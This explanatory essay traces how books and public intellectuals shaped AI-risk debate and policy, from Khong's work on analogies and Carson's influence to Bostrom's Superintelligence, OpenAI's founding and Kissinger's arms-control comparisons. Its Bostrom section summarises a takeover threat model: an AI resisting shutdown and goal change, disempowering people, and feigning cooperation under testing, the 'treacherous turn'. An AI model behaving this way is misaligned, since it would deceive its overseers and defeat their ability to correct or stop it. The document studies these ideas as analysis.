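# Historians, public intellectuals and popular books in the debate over AI risk

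## How a book or essay can influence policy

Much of the public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from people who do not build it. Historians, philosophers, journalists and clergy have written best-selling books, essays and speeches about these dangers, and politicians quote them. Some warn that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others worry more about jobs, elections or the power of the companies that sell AI. Whether this writing is right is a separate question from whether it changes any law.

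AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes severe harm. The term covers very different harms, such as a terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot's help or a system resisting its makers' attempts to shut it down. Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A system that outdid the best scientists, generals and salespeople at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

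A public intellectual is a writer or scholar who addresses a general audience on public questions, often outside the field of their training. A well-known example is Yuval Noah Harari, who trained as a historian of warfare and now lectures on AI. His authority has a different basis from an AI researcher's. A researcher can say how engineers trained a system and what it did in a test, and other researchers can often rerun the test. A public intellectual relies on knowledge of how earlier societies handled new powers, skill in moral argument, a religious office, or a large readership. None of these shows what a particular model can do. But knowing how neural networks work is not enough to predict how parliaments or armies will react to them, and many researchers work for companies with a stake in the answer.

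The two groups overlap. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom have studied superintelligence for decades, and insiders sometimes write like preachers. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, describes both Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Garrison Lovely, a journalist who attacks the industry, as "prophets".

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some causes, dangers and remedies stand out more than others. The survey experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* presented AI to some people as "social progress" and to others as a "Pandora's box". Those who saw the progress text reported more support for AI. Pictures, including those of menacing film robots, made no difference.

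### What an analogy does in a decision

Historians mostly argue by comparison, and some scientists distrust them for it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), objected to the many articles saying that AI is just like some earlier invention. Barak thinks that modern AI is fundamentally new, that nobody understands it well enough to make confident comparisons, and that general readers are the most likely to be misled by them.

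Decision-makers still compare present problems with past ones, and the best-known study of how they do so concerns war. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) asked whether American leaders who invoked past conflicts when they chose to fight in Vietnam in 1965 were thinking with those comparisons or only using them to sell a decision. It is reasonable to suspect the latter. In 1956, for example, the British prime minister Anthony Eden likened Egypt's president Nasser to Hitler in a letter to President Eisenhower when he wanted American backing for force. Khong drew on interviews with senior officials and on declassified documents, in which the officials had no public to persuade, and concluded that the analogies influenced their thinking.

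In *Analogies at War*, Khong argues that a historical analogy, a comparison with a past event used to judge a present choice, helps a leader in six ways. It defines the situation, indicates the stakes and suggests a remedy. It also helps the leader judge whether each option will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. To an official thinking of Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, the fighting in Vietnam looked like foreign aggression rather than civil war, the stakes were a larger war later, and the remedy was to stand firm now. Korea supported the same diagnosis but added a warning, because China had entered that war in 1950 as American troops neared its border. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggested that outsiders could not win, but Khong finds that it influenced officials less than Munich and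 Korea did.

The Korean analogy is Khong's best evidence because it fits the amount of force that President Johnson chose, whereas an analogy used only as rhetoric would fit any amount. Johnson escalated gradually, enough to hold South Vietnam without provoking China. Khong is critical of this kind of reasoning, though, because leaders tend to choose analogies for superficial similarities and keep them despite contrary evidence.

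*AI is Like…* (2023), a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "the new electricity". Maas finds that metaphors influence what engineers invent, how scholars study the effects, which effects reach the political agenda, which options policymakers consider, and how legislatures and courts treat the result. The American military's description of the internet as a "space", a domain of conflict like land or sea, supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The comparison a court chooses for a chatbot may also make a large financial difference to its maker. If the court likens the chatbot to a search engine, the maker may share the protection that American law gives websites for what their users post, but if it treats the chatbot as producing content of its own, the maker is responsible for the chatbot's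 falsehoods.

Maas reports that the effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing more than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured policing. Campaigners helped win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines by emphasising gruesome injuries, but the same approach has been less effective in the campaign against "killer robots".

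Suppose a company plans to publish a powerful AI model on the internet, where anyone can download and alter it. A legislator who thinks of AI as a tool sees a product launch, which could go wrong because of a defect or a careless user. The law already addresses both through safety standards, liability for the maker, and criminal charges for people who misuse the product. In Maas's table, the tool metaphor draws attention to reliability and engineering, since a tool has no standing of its own.

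If a legislator calls an AI model a weapon, publishing it counts as proliferation. The main concerns are then who can get the model, whether anyone can trace it and what a terrorist could do with it. Licences, export controls and inspections fit these concerns, and sharing a download link may itself become an offence.

If a book describes AI as a new species, legislators have to ask whether anyone should create it, because it acts for itself and no user is to blame for what it does. That favours a moratorium, or the kind of containment that laboratories use for live pathogens. The description also raises the possibility that people owe AI something, which nobody would think about a drill or a missile.

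None of these remedies follows strictly from its metaphor. Aircraft, for example, are tools, but governments license them. A government that sees AI as a weapon may rush to build it instead of restricting it. Both responses appear in the comparison with nuclear arms, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds dominant in proposals about global catastrophe. The three labels are also not the only options. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues for treating AI systems as "societal actors" alongside states, firms and individuals, and denies that this portrays them as human. The metaphor does determine where the argument starts, and therefore which side has to justify departing from that starting point.

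Official reports also use historical comparisons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons about transparency from tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented critical data. It carefully limits the comparison, saying that it does not mean to ascribe those companies' motives to AI developers.

### From page to policy

An analogy can affect a decision only once it reaches a decision-maker. The most direct route is for a president or minister to read the book and act differently as a result, which requires no public involvement. This kind of influence leaves historians little evidence, because people read in private.

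A phrase can spread an argument to people who never read the original text. Critics of language models coined "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 academic paper. Many people who use the phrase have never read the paper, but they still adopt its argument that the models mimic language without understanding it.

Legislators can also cite a book to support a position, often one they already held, by holding it up in a hearing or reading a page into the official record. This makes the position look independently supported.

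Changing public opinion is a slower route to influencing policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, starts from the premise that public preferences increasingly limit what elected officials can credibly do about AI, now that the subject has entered mass politics. But it finds that current approaches to regulation often differ from what citizens prefer, which is a reason not to expect too much from this route. Publishers and advocacy groups can organise a campaign without waiting for opinion to change, by sending early copies to officials, arranging briefings and having a draft bill ready. In such a campaign, the book may do more to introduce advocates to officials than to cause a change in policy.

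The weakest evidence that a text influenced policy is a claim by someone with an interest in saying so. Authors and publishers benefit from such claims, as do politicians who want to appear well read. A bill, hearing or named consultation that documents a link between the text and a political act is stronger evidence. It shows that the text reached the people involved, but the act might have happened anyway.

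The strongest evidence of influence is a measured change in readers compared with similar people who did not read the text. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used this design. Participants answered questions before and after reading one of several packets of articles, including one labelled "Doomsday" that focused on severe, large-scale risks to society. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides weaker evidence because it surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk before and after the event but used older polls as its benchmark instead of a comparison group. Even a good experiment measures only what people say after reading, so it does not show whether the text later affects legislation.

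### Tuchman and the Cuban missile crisis

Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, published early in 1962, describes how European leaders stumbled into the First World War through miscalculation and mobilisation plans too rigid to stop. That October the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy held off bombing them, ordered a naval "quarantine" of the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The History News Network article *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War* says it is very likely that no popular history has done more than Tuchman's to inform a president's actions in a crisis.

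Nearly all the evidence that Tuchman's *The Guns of August* influenced Kennedy is testimony. The Library of America, which publishes Tuchman, has collected the main accounts. Kennedy told his brother Robert that he would not follow a course that would let someone write a comparable book called "The Missiles of October". The National Endowment for the Humanities' *The Dramatist* places the conversation on the evening of 26 October, with the aides Kenny O'Donnell and Ted Sorensen present. General Maxwell Taylor, the president's chief military adviser, remembered Kennedy quoting Tuchman as proof that generals tend to offer only one inflexible plan. These recollections come from Kennedy's own circle and were published after his death.

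In July 1962 Kennedy wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that "failure of communication, misunderstanding and mutual irritation" had often played a part in past wars. This sounds like Tuchman, though Kennedy doesn't name a book in that sentence.

Historians disagree partly about how reliable the witnesses are. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person from outside the crisis committee to hear the secret recordings of its meetings. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern calls Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, the book that made the Tuchman remark about the "Missiles of October" famous, a largely fictional account. The memoir portrays Kennedy as a dove, but on the tapes he presses for an invasion. Stern does not discuss the Tuchman remark, but a memoir that misrepresents its author's own role is weak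 evidence for it.

The same tapes show the president overruling almost all his advisers to accept the missile trade, so his restraint was real, but its source remains uncertain. The failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had already given him cause to doubt military advice, and no record can show what he would have done if he had not read Tuchman. The historian William Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes a wider shift in the scholarship from brilliant crisis management towards misconceptions, last-minute compromise and luck. A larger role for luck would leave less room for any book to have decided the outcome.

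Still, the episode fits Khong's account well. On 19 October the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, told Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. The Munich analogy implied using force at once, while the analogy with 1914 implied delaying and giving the other side a way out. Academic reviewers had faulted Tuchman's book for being one-sided about Germany, but it could be useful to Kennedy even if they were right.

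### Carson and pesticide law

The political response to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is much better documented. Carson, a marine biologist and popular science writer, argued that synthetic pesticides such as DDT were poisoning wildlife and people. *The New Yorker* ran excerpts in June 1962, and the book followed in September. Michelle Mart's *Rhetoric and Response* (2010) recounts that by mid-August four members of Congress had read passages into the Congressional Record. On 29 August a reporter asked President Kennedy whether the government was looking into pesticides, and he replied that it was, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book" (Environment & Society Portal, *The US Federal Government Responds*).

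In May 1963 the President's Science Advisory Committee released its report, *Use of Pesticides*. In a statement at the front, Kennedy said he had already told the agencies to carry out its recommendations and prepare proposals for legislation. Time magazine noted that the report mentioned Carson only once but said people had been "generally unaware" of the toxicity of pesticides before her book. In June Carson testified before two Senate committees. Congress later passed a bill ending "protest registrations", a loophole that let manufacturers sell pesticides the Department of Agriculture had refused to register.

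Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* reached people through several routes at once. Her agent sent advance proofs to scientists and social leaders, garden clubs held meetings on the book, and a CBS television programme in April 1963 drew 10 to 15 million viewers, many of whom had not read it. The interior secretary, Stewart Udall, used Carson's language about the "balance of nature" in a speech. Because these routes overlapped, nobody can say how much effect the printed book had by itself.

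Some historians doubt that *Silent Spring* began the change. Mart points to the federal spraying campaigns against fire ants and gypsy moths in 1957, which killed fish and birds and led to protests and a lawsuit. Mart also points to a national scare in 1959 over weedkiller on cranberries. Others doubt that much changed. Pesticide sales rose by more than 16 per cent in 1962 and were still rising the next spring. The historian Thomas Dunlap, whom Mart quotes, concluded that neither the book nor the controversy significantly altered pesticide use or regulation, and that some of the chemicals that replaced DDT were more toxic.

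A more prominent dispute concerns claims that credit Carson with too much influence. The physician Paul Offit has blamed her campaign for a total ban on DDT and millions of deaths, and wrote that the Environmental Protection Agency banned the chemical "immediately" upon its founding in December 1970. A 2017 column in the *Los Angeles Times* disputed this chronology. The agency's general ban came in 1972, ten years after the book.

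Mart attributes the mixed record to how Carson and her allies framed their case. They feared that critics would dismiss her as a crank, so they kept repeating that she opposed only the "indiscriminate" use of pesticides. That won her a hearing in Washington, but it also implied that pesticides had a proper use, and the chemical industry could agree with that. By 1994 pesticide use on American farms had doubled.

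## Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence" (2014)

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced the AI industry directly, whereas *Silent Spring* had influenced the chemical industry through Congress. Within eighteen months of the publication of *Superintelligence*, two of the book's admirers had helped found OpenAI, a laboratory for building the technology that Bostrom warned about.

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Oxford University Press published the book in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Many of its ideas were older. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had imagined a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, and suggested that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

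### The argument

The argument starts with a machine that can do AI research about as well as its makers. It could improve its own design, and the improved version would be better at making further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In Bostrom's formula, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. While people do the work, their number and talent limit the effort. Once the system does most of the work itself, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort, so growth accelerates unless further improvement becomes harder just as fast. Bostrom thought that such a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. A project a few months ahead of its rivals might then gain enough power to dominate the world, and nobody would get a second attempt at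 making the machine safe.

Bostrom thinks intelligence need not bring good values with it, which makes a fast takeoff more worrying. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction and planning, and a system can be very good at planning without caring about anything that people care about. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't show that a harmful goal is likely.

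The next step in the argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, extends the danger to machines with almost any final goal. A machine will usually achieve its goal better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged, becomes smarter, and acquires better technology and more resources. People might try to switch it off or change its goal, and they use resources it could use, so it could have reason to disempower them even if it didn't hate them.

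Bostrom argues that it is very hard to write down a good goal for the machine. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the designers change the instruction to "make us happy", it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. The machine may understand that they meant something else, but understanding this doesn't change its goal. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a machine that is still weak has a reason to cooperate until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the later change in its behaviour the "treacherous turn".

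The steps depend on each other. If AI improves slowly enough, people can correct a bad goal before the machine becomes too powerful. A fast takeoff is also much less frightening if designers can reliably give the machine good goals.

### The sparrows and the paperclips

The book opens with a fable about some sparrows who, tired of building nests, decide that an owl could help them and protect them from the cat. They set out to find an egg or an abandoned chick. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow with a fretful temperament, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, and find it very difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

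A reader needs no computer science to see that the sparrows are doing things in the wrong order. In Khong's terms, the fable defines the situation and suggests a remedy, which is to solve the control problem before building the machine. But the danger is built into the fable, because everyone knows that owls eat sparrows, whereas Bostrom needs several chapters to argue that a superintelligence would threaten people at all.

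In Bostrom's paperclip example, an AI that runs a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it ends up turning the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. The story involves no malice or robot uprising, so it corrects the picture that most people have from films. Setting a limit doesn't obviously help, because a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, and may keep using resources to check.

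The example is also easy to mock, because it seems that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would realise that nobody wanted this. Bostrom answers that a machine could know what people want without wanting it too, but retellings often omit this distinction. The journalist Steven Levy still used the paperclips to introduce the book in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’* (May 2026). Many people first met the argument in Urban's blog essay *The AI Revolution* (2015), which replaces the paperclip factory with a machine that practises handwriting. The essay's second part opens with a quotation from Bostrom.

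### Musk, Gates and Altman

On 3 August 2014, a month before the American edition appeared, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduces the post, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reports that users shared and liked it thousands of times. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that Musk's comments came after he read Bostrom. But Musk was already worried before the book came out, and said in a television interview that June that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on them.

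Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned. He recommended *Superintelligence* at a conference in China that March, and in June 2016 named it one of two books people should read about AI. These public endorsements of the argument are not evidence that Gates or Microsoft did anything differently as a result.

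Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote about the subject at more length. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (February 2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. His explanation closely follows Bostrom's. He wrote that a machine could be a threat without being evil, because most goals could make use of resources that humans are using, just as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands without wishing them ill. In part 2 he called on governments to monitor the most advanced projects, require safeguards and pay for safety research. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

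In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million, part of it from another funder, to 37 research projects, including a centre for AI policy led by Bostrom. Few people had funded this kind of research before. The book deserves some credit for Musk's gift, since he had praised it five months earlier, but the institute predates the book, and its founders had just brought Musk together with leading AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico.

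OpenAI followed in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Elektor's *OpenAI* used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to explain the plan to share AI widely so that no single state or company would control it. Bostrom had doubts about this plan, arguing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing everything would probably make the competition closer and leave the leader less time to stop and make a system safe.

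### Traces in government

Governments noticed the argument but mostly didn't act on it. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) describes the idea of an intelligence explosion and concludes that fears of superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. According to the report, the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with present ones, such as security and privacy, while supporting longer-term research. It is not clear that officials got the idea from Bostrom, because Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" was already fifty years old.

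In 2014 Bostrom gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on digital skills, which was studying how to prepare British workers for new technology. In 2016 the House of Commons science committee held an inquiry into robotics and AI, mainly concerned with skills, bias and accountability. The Commons committee proposed a standing commission on the technology's social, ethical and legal effects.

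The investor Ian Hogarth wrote *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, which he thought a few friends might like. He picked out the surveys in which AI experts gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. In June 2023 the British government made him chair of the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The notes show that a future official took the book seriously, but it was at most a distant cause of his appointment. Ministers appointed him after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and he had published a much-discussed newspaper essay on its dangers.

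### Did the warning help to start the race?

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that teams racing to build it first would each be tempted to spend less on safety, and he recommended collaboration. His critics now argue that warnings like his made the race worse by convincing ambitious people that AI would be the most powerful technology in history and that somebody careless would own it unless they built it first.

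There is good evidence that this reasoning influenced OpenAI's founders. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), who covered the trial for the Associated Press, describe the two men's shared concern about protecting humanity from AI as central to the case. According to The Decoder, Musk testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million, recruited its key people and come up with the idea for it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave OpenAI a grant of $30 million.

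The evidence about Bostrom's book in particular is weaker. Under oath, Musk traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to his testimony, as reported in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, before the book came out, while the *New York Times* dates it to 2015. Musk also had a reason to tell the story this way, because his case, as Fortune (2026) notes, rested on the claim that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission as a nonprofit. Altman has given the most credit to a different writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on AI risk predate Bostrom's book. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had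 perhaps "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what human minds can.

Those who doubt the charge reply that companies would have built advanced AI anyway. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in December 2013, and Google bought the British company DeepMind a month later, both before *Superintelligence* appeared. Musk told the court that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*).

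This reply shows that AI research would have continued, but not that it would have moved as fast. A company with no serious rival can take its time, and OpenAI gave Google a rival. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023, so three of Google's main competitors can be traced to people who had said that AI might be catastrophic. Even DeepMind is a poor example of a company that ignored the warnings, since its co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that AI was his "number one risk for this century". Fear of AI very probably made the race start sooner. Bostrom's book was one source of that fear for both Musk and Altman, but neither has named it as the reason for founding OpenAI.

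### Early criticism

Some critics attacked Bostrom's timetable. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5 per cent said it was more than 25 years away and 25 per cent said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that experts did not regard it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. They were right about the logic, and the timetable has since become much harder to dismiss.

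In the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski questioned the idea of intelligence itself. He set out the premises Bostrom needs and offered everyday counterexamples, such as that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier and that very intelligent people are often lazy. The cat is a poor example, because humans still decide where cats live and whether they breed. The laziness example doesn't settle much either, since Bostrom's machine has a goal that its designers gave it. Cegłowski is more persuasive on self-improvement. Bostrom's ratio gives an intelligence explosion only if improvement does not become much harder as the system gets smarter, and the ratio cannot show whether that is so.

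Other objections came from people who expected superintelligence and wanted to build it. Goertzel (2015), an AI developer, read Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation and perhaps a small group of government-approved researchers. He compared Bostrom's picture with a theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps changing as it develops instead of pursuing one fixed goal. If that is how advanced minds work, a paperclip maximiser is a misleading model for them. Bostrom would answer that a system with a goal has a reason to protect it from change, though this assumes it already has a definite goal.

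This dispute changed with the arrival of language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text without anyone writing those values down. Some critics take this as evidence that Bostrom exaggerated the difficulty of specifying what people want. His defenders reply that he always expected a superintelligence to understand human wishes and doubted only that it would act on them. The reply represents the book fairly, but the critics still have a point, because designers can now try to train a system to follow a concept of good behaviour it has already learned.

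### Bostrom's later position

Bostrom's emphasis has changed. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well and nobody needed to work. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* jokes that he got famous for asking what happens if technology is really bad and has now asked what happens if it is really good. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) recounts that Oxford closed his institute in 2024, which he called "death by bureaucracy". In a 2025 working paper on "open global investment", he proposed that companies develop AGI under government oversight and sell shares to investors worldwide, so that many countries would have a stake in the result.

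The sharpest change came in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die of something. In response to Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

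His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. He supposes that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 per cent.

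Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, while the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. The best time to wait is then

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent. If safety research reduces it by 10 per cent a year, the formula recommends waiting a little over nine years, and then launching with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. If research reduces the risk by 90 per cent a year, the best wait is less than two years. At 1 per cent a year the formula recommends launching immediately, because waiting achieves too little.

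In more detailed versions of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before its full release, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This nearly reverses the advice in the sparrow fable. The sparrows who stayed behind had no owl to practise on, which Bostrom now treats as a reason to get the owl sooner.

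*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive, so it doesn't refute the earlier book. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had included everyone who might live in the future, and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. *Superintelligence* ends by giving priority to reducing that risk, at least from an impersonal point of view. When Levy objected that extinction would also prevent any more people from being born, Bostrom, who calls himself a "fretful optimist", answered that he had been very concerned with that but was addressing a different question in this paper. In a preface to the online version, he says that he set the impersonal analysis aside for future work that "might never get done".

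Bostrom also says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A campaign might intensify competition between countries by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance, and critics make a similar charge against his own book. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may also stop listening to those who gave them.

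Many readers have still taken the paper as advice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences, called the paper an argument for "AI accelerationism", which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

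## The atomic bomb as a model for AI

Bostrom argued from fables and formulas, but people who advise governments usually want a precedent, and their favourite for AI is the atomic bomb. Scientists built it in secret, in what they believed was a race against Nazi Germany, and governments then spent decades negotiating limits on it. People who want the United States to be the first to build superintelligence cite the Manhattan Project, while those who want an agreement with China cite the later treaties.

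### Henry Kissinger's comparisons

Henry Kissinger had firsthand experience of nuclear diplomacy. He wrote his Harvard doctorate on the peace that followed Napoleon's defeat, became well known in 1957 for a book on nuclear strategy, and helped negotiate the first limits on Soviet and American missiles as President Nixon's national security adviser. He became interested in AI late and almost by accident. He recalled in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a June 2018 essay for The Atlantic, that he had been about to skip a conference session on AI when the speaker began to describe a program that had taught itself the board game Go.

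In that essay, Kissinger compared AI with the printing press, which had helped reason replace faith as the main source of authority. He did not mention the bomb. He wondered whether humanity might share the fate of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He worried that AI would misread instructions because it lacks context, that it would change how people think, and that it might reach good answers nobody could explain. He used Go to illustrate the second worry. Human players had wanted both to win and to learn about strategy in general, whereas the program plays only to win. He proposed a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to relate AI to humanistic traditions. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), the philosopher Yuk Hui read Kissinger as describing a technology that overtakes the philosophy it grew from.

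In *The Age of AI* (2021), Kissinger, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote mostly about knowledge and perception, but also about rivalry between states. Gizmodo's *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War* noted how closely their account of that rivalry followed the Cold War balance of power. By November 2022 Kissinger was calling AI the new frontier of arms control. Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* that he told an audience at Washington National Cathedral that without limits "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". Three months later he returned to the comparison with the printing press in an essay on ChatGPT with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, which Berkowitz (2023) discussed in *The New Human-Machine World*. His last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt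 and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out in November 2024, a year after his death. One of its questions is whether people should become more like AI or make AI more like themselves.

Kissinger seems to have compared AI to both printing and the atomic bomb at the same time. The two comparisons lead to different advice, as Khong's account of analogies would predict. A country needs philosophers to make sense of AI if it resembles printing, but negotiators if it resembles the bomb.

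Kissinger set out the second case most fully in October 2023 in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who had written a standard study of the Cuban missile crisis. The paper starts from the fact that Washington and Moscow found common interests even while racing to build larger arsenals. Neither wanted other countries or terrorists to get the bomb, so they discussed how to guard their weapons and later sponsored the 1968 treaty against its spread. They stopped testing in the atmosphere because the fallout harmed their own citizens. Once each could destroy the other even after being attacked first, they also limited missile defences, since a country that felt protected might be tempted to strike first.

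Kissinger and Allison reject bolder plans. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. In their view, Musk's call for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governing body repeat the mistake of the US proposal, because each requires leading states to give up some sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

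Kissinger had witnessed a partial exception in 1969, when Nixon gave up offensive biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This does little to support the case for a pause in AI development, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-warfare programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons.

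Kissinger and Allison proposed that Presidents Biden and Xi meet privately to compare their fears about AI and appoint a joint group of scientists to advise them. At home, they wanted a national commission and compulsory tests for extreme risks before companies release new models. In the long run, they favoured an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This resembles Marcus's proposal, which they had just dismissed, though they expected their agency to grow out of an agreement between governments.

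The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* does not address the difficulty Washington would face in asking Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while using export controls to keep advanced chips out of China. The Soviet Union had its own bomb when it agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas China would be helping to enforce a system partly directed at itself.

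### Did Kissinger change policy?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, two months after Kissinger's Atlantic essay, and Schmidt became its chairman. The proposal predated the essay, as Representative Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill for such a body that March. The commission also had a different purpose from the one Kissinger had wanted. He had complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses for security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition, and the commission's whole task was security.

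The commission's final report in 2021 urged the government to spend far more on AI to stay ahead of China. Kissinger and Allison later held it up as a model and said it had given "impetus and direction" to American military and intelligence programmes. Kissinger's friendship with Schmidt was the obvious link between his writing and the commission, but Schmidt could also have influenced Kissinger, since he knew the technology and Kissinger admitted that he himself did not.

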